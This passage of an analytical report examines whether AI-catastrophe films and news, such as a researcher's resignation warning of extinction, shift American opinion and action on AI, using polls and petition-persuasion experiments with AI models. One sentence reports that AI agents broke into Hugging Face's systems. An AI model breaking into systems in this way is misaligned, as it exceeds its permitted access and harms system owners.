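Trippenbach and colleagues think this low salience matters because public opinion influences policy less when an issue is not prominent, leaving officials and organised interests more room to decide it among themselves. On this view, a film that moved people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned would have little political effect unless it also moved AI up their list of problems.

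US congressional staff seem to have noticed that voters rank AI low. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staff predicted in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. These are guesses about voters, but staff may still act on them.

People also worry more about some other harms from AI than about existential risk. In June 2026 Anthropic published a survey of 51,993 Americans, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarises in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% of respondents worried about job losses, 56% about becoming dependent on AI for thinking, and 52% about misinformation. Many more worried about criminal use and surveillance than about AI acting out of control. Anthropic sells AI,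 so it has an interest in the answers, but Quinnipiac found a similar pattern. When it asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

Films about AI catastrophe mostly show the danger from autonomous machines. If such films were the main source of public fear, autonomous machines should probably rank higher among public concerns than they do. This is only indirect evidence, since people may worry more about misuse because they have already seen it happen.

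Even the fear of losing work is partly a fear for other people. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. That is seven points more than a year earlier, but far below the 64% in an Anthropic survey who worried about job losses. The two surveys questioned different groups, so the gap is only a rough sign of psychological distance.

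### The surge of September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By 10 September, Bolt (2026) was raising questions about the story on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies then called for a slowdown, which President Trump opposed because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

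Pollsters responded with several surveys in quick succession. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

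These results show how people felt during the surge, but only a question that pollsters had asked before can show a change.

| Answer | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different (March 2026) | 53% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
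| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The first row comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Its results from before and after Coxon's resignation are the closest to that event, and they differ by just three points. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, chance alone could produce a difference of up to four points. The second row, from Quinnipiac, shows almost no change over six months. Both questions are about AI's general effects, so someone who had just begun to worry about extinction might answer them as before.

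The rise among liberals is too large to dismiss as chance, but concern did not climb steadily over the three years between the two figures. When YouGov repeated its question in November 2023, the share of Americans who were concerned had fallen from 46% to 43%. By the end of 2024 it was 36% in a survey with the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. In September 2026, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned, so concern has probably risen in both groups since that low point. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risks from AI, but that judgement is now out of date given the newer figures.

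Some of the increase in general worry also came before the surge. YouGov found in June 2025 that a growing share of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively. Pew figures reported in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) show that by August 2026 more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

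The surge extended beyond the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings that September.

Concern about AI has also become more partisan. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, and a Clearer Thinking survey on 16 concerns about AI found that political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern. In late September 2026, however, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump's opposition to a slowdown may explain part of this gap, though a poll cannot show this. It is now harder for a film-maker to reach both parties than it was in 2023.

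Seven weeks after the resignation, AI was still not a leading election issue, though the surge may have moved it up the list. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in late October.

### Can films take any of the credit?

The polls cannot separate the effect of films and videos from that of other events. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix in the same month that Coxon resigned and company leaders called for a slowdown. Two months earlier, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A September poll measures the combined effect of all these events, along with any effect of people using better AI systems themselves.

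Release dates can at least rule out some films as an influence on poll results. *AI Gone Wild* appeared on 12 October, so it cannot have influenced the September polls.

Audience size also limits a film's direct effect on public concern. About 106,000 people saw *The AI Doc* during its first two weeks in cinemas, or roughly 0.04% of American adults. Even if all of them had become newly concerned, no national poll could have detected the change. The 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027* had more than 10 million views worldwide. If each view had come from a different American adult, about 4% of adults would have seen it, and if one in ten of them had become concerned as a result, national concern would have risen by about 0.4 points. Many such videos could together produce a visible change, but a poll would not show which of them had caused it.

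Quinnipiac published one of its two polls three days after *The AI Doc* opened and the other at the end of September. The period between them covers nearly all of the film's cinema run, its arrival on Netflix and the surge, so comparing the polls gives a rough indication of whether these events changed opinion. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. Either the events had little combined effect on that belief, or something else offset it.

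Films could have had an indirect effect that this arithmetic does not capture. People who had seen an AI takeover on screen may have found Coxon's warning easier to imagine, just as an image of a Terminator seemed to strengthen a written warning in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. Journalists may also have been more willing to cover the resignation because the story was familiar. Neither effect would show up as a difference between viewers and non-viewers.

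Pollsters tend to expect real events to have the larger effect. In a conversation published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs wondered what would make AI a more salient issue and feared that the answer "is a crisis". The participants compared AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. They also noted that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

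Concern jumped in Britain in 2023 and in both countries in 2026 after dramatic news, which appears to support this view. But pollsters rush to ask about AI when it is in the news and seldom run a survey just before and after a popular video, so they are much more likely to record a jump that follows a resignation than one that follows a film.

A better study would survey the same people before and after a film's release and record who had seen it and who had followed the news. Researchers could also use Jacobsen's method for *An Inconvenient Truth*. *The AI Doc* opened in only 786 cinemas, so if they had the postcodes of petition signers, they could compare petition signing near those cinemas with signing further away. This would not work for the Netflix release, which reached the whole country at once.

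### From concern to political action

People who worry about AI can vote on it only if the candidates differ, and many Americans see neither party as representing their views. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of 12 policy areas. The budget deficit was second, at 33%. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Concern may fail to affect votes both because people rank AI low and because they doubt that their vote can influence AI policy.

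Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, give people a clearer target than warnings about extinction usually do. A proposed data centre has an address and usually needs official permission, so its opponents know whom to approach and what to ask for. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed having one built locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres became prominent in several major midterm races.

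But opposition to a data centre is poor evidence of concern about extinction, since people may object to its noise or its use of water and electricity. Public action on AI safety can look small by comparison. A photograph with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on the subject. The size of a movement can't be judged from one photograph, and protest is among the most demanding things a campaign can ask of people.

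Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Answering a poll is the least demanding way to support regulation, so this result doesn't indicate how many of those people would sign a petition or write a letter.

### Experiments with real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same people. Its two experiments included 14,779 adults in Britain, some of whom took part in both. Each participant chatted by text with an AI model, typically for about seven minutes. In most cases the model's task was to persuade the person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, animal welfare or child poverty. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

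Participants could then open a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who completed every step.

| Outcome | First experiment (September 2025) | Second experiment (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed money to the campaign rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
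| Donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | not measured |
| Support for the petition (standard deviations) | not given as one figure | +0.15 |

The effects on signing the petition are large, with almost 20 more people in every hundred signing. In many cases they are larger than the effects of canvassing or mass messaging in earlier research. Support for the petition changed much less, by 0.15 standard deviations, which is smaller than the average effect of a fear appeal.

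The second experiment compared eight strategies, all of which increased signing. A mixture of all the strategies did best (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6). In another strategy, the model was told to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice. This ranked below the top three but was not the weakest, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points. Showing people how individual actions produce results, which should raise response efficacy, also ranked below the top three.

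So emotion helped, but it wasn't especially effective at getting people to act. The strategy was also quite unlike a frightening film because it relied on outrage and sympathy rather than fear, and the model could respond to each person's objections.

Effects on attitudes were only weakly correlated with effects on behaviour. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but the worst way to get signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

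These correlations are very imprecise because they rest on so few points. The true value of the first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the second is even wider. They also compare kinds of conversation rather than individuals, so a person who comes to support a cause may still be more likely to sign for it. The results do show that the message that changes the most minds does not necessarily produce the most action. Most studies of AI warnings measure only opinions, so their results could favour a message that produces less action.

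The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. An AI film might similarly make newcomers more sympathetic but prompt action only from viewers who were already worried. That would fit Siliconversations' success in getting its regular viewers to email politicians.

A film probably would not produce effects this large. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part and gave them the chance to sign immediately after the conversation, whereas most cinemagoers could not look for a petition until they had gone home. Signing also takes little effort compared with lobbying or protest. One petition opposed facial recognition, which relies on AI, but none concerned a catastrophe caused by AI. The closest parallel was a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament petition in the first experiment, which called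 for action to stop the risk of nuclear war. The effect on signing was fairly consistent across all eight causes, so people can be persuaded to sign a petition about a catastrophe they have never experienced, at least when someone asks them to sign straight away.
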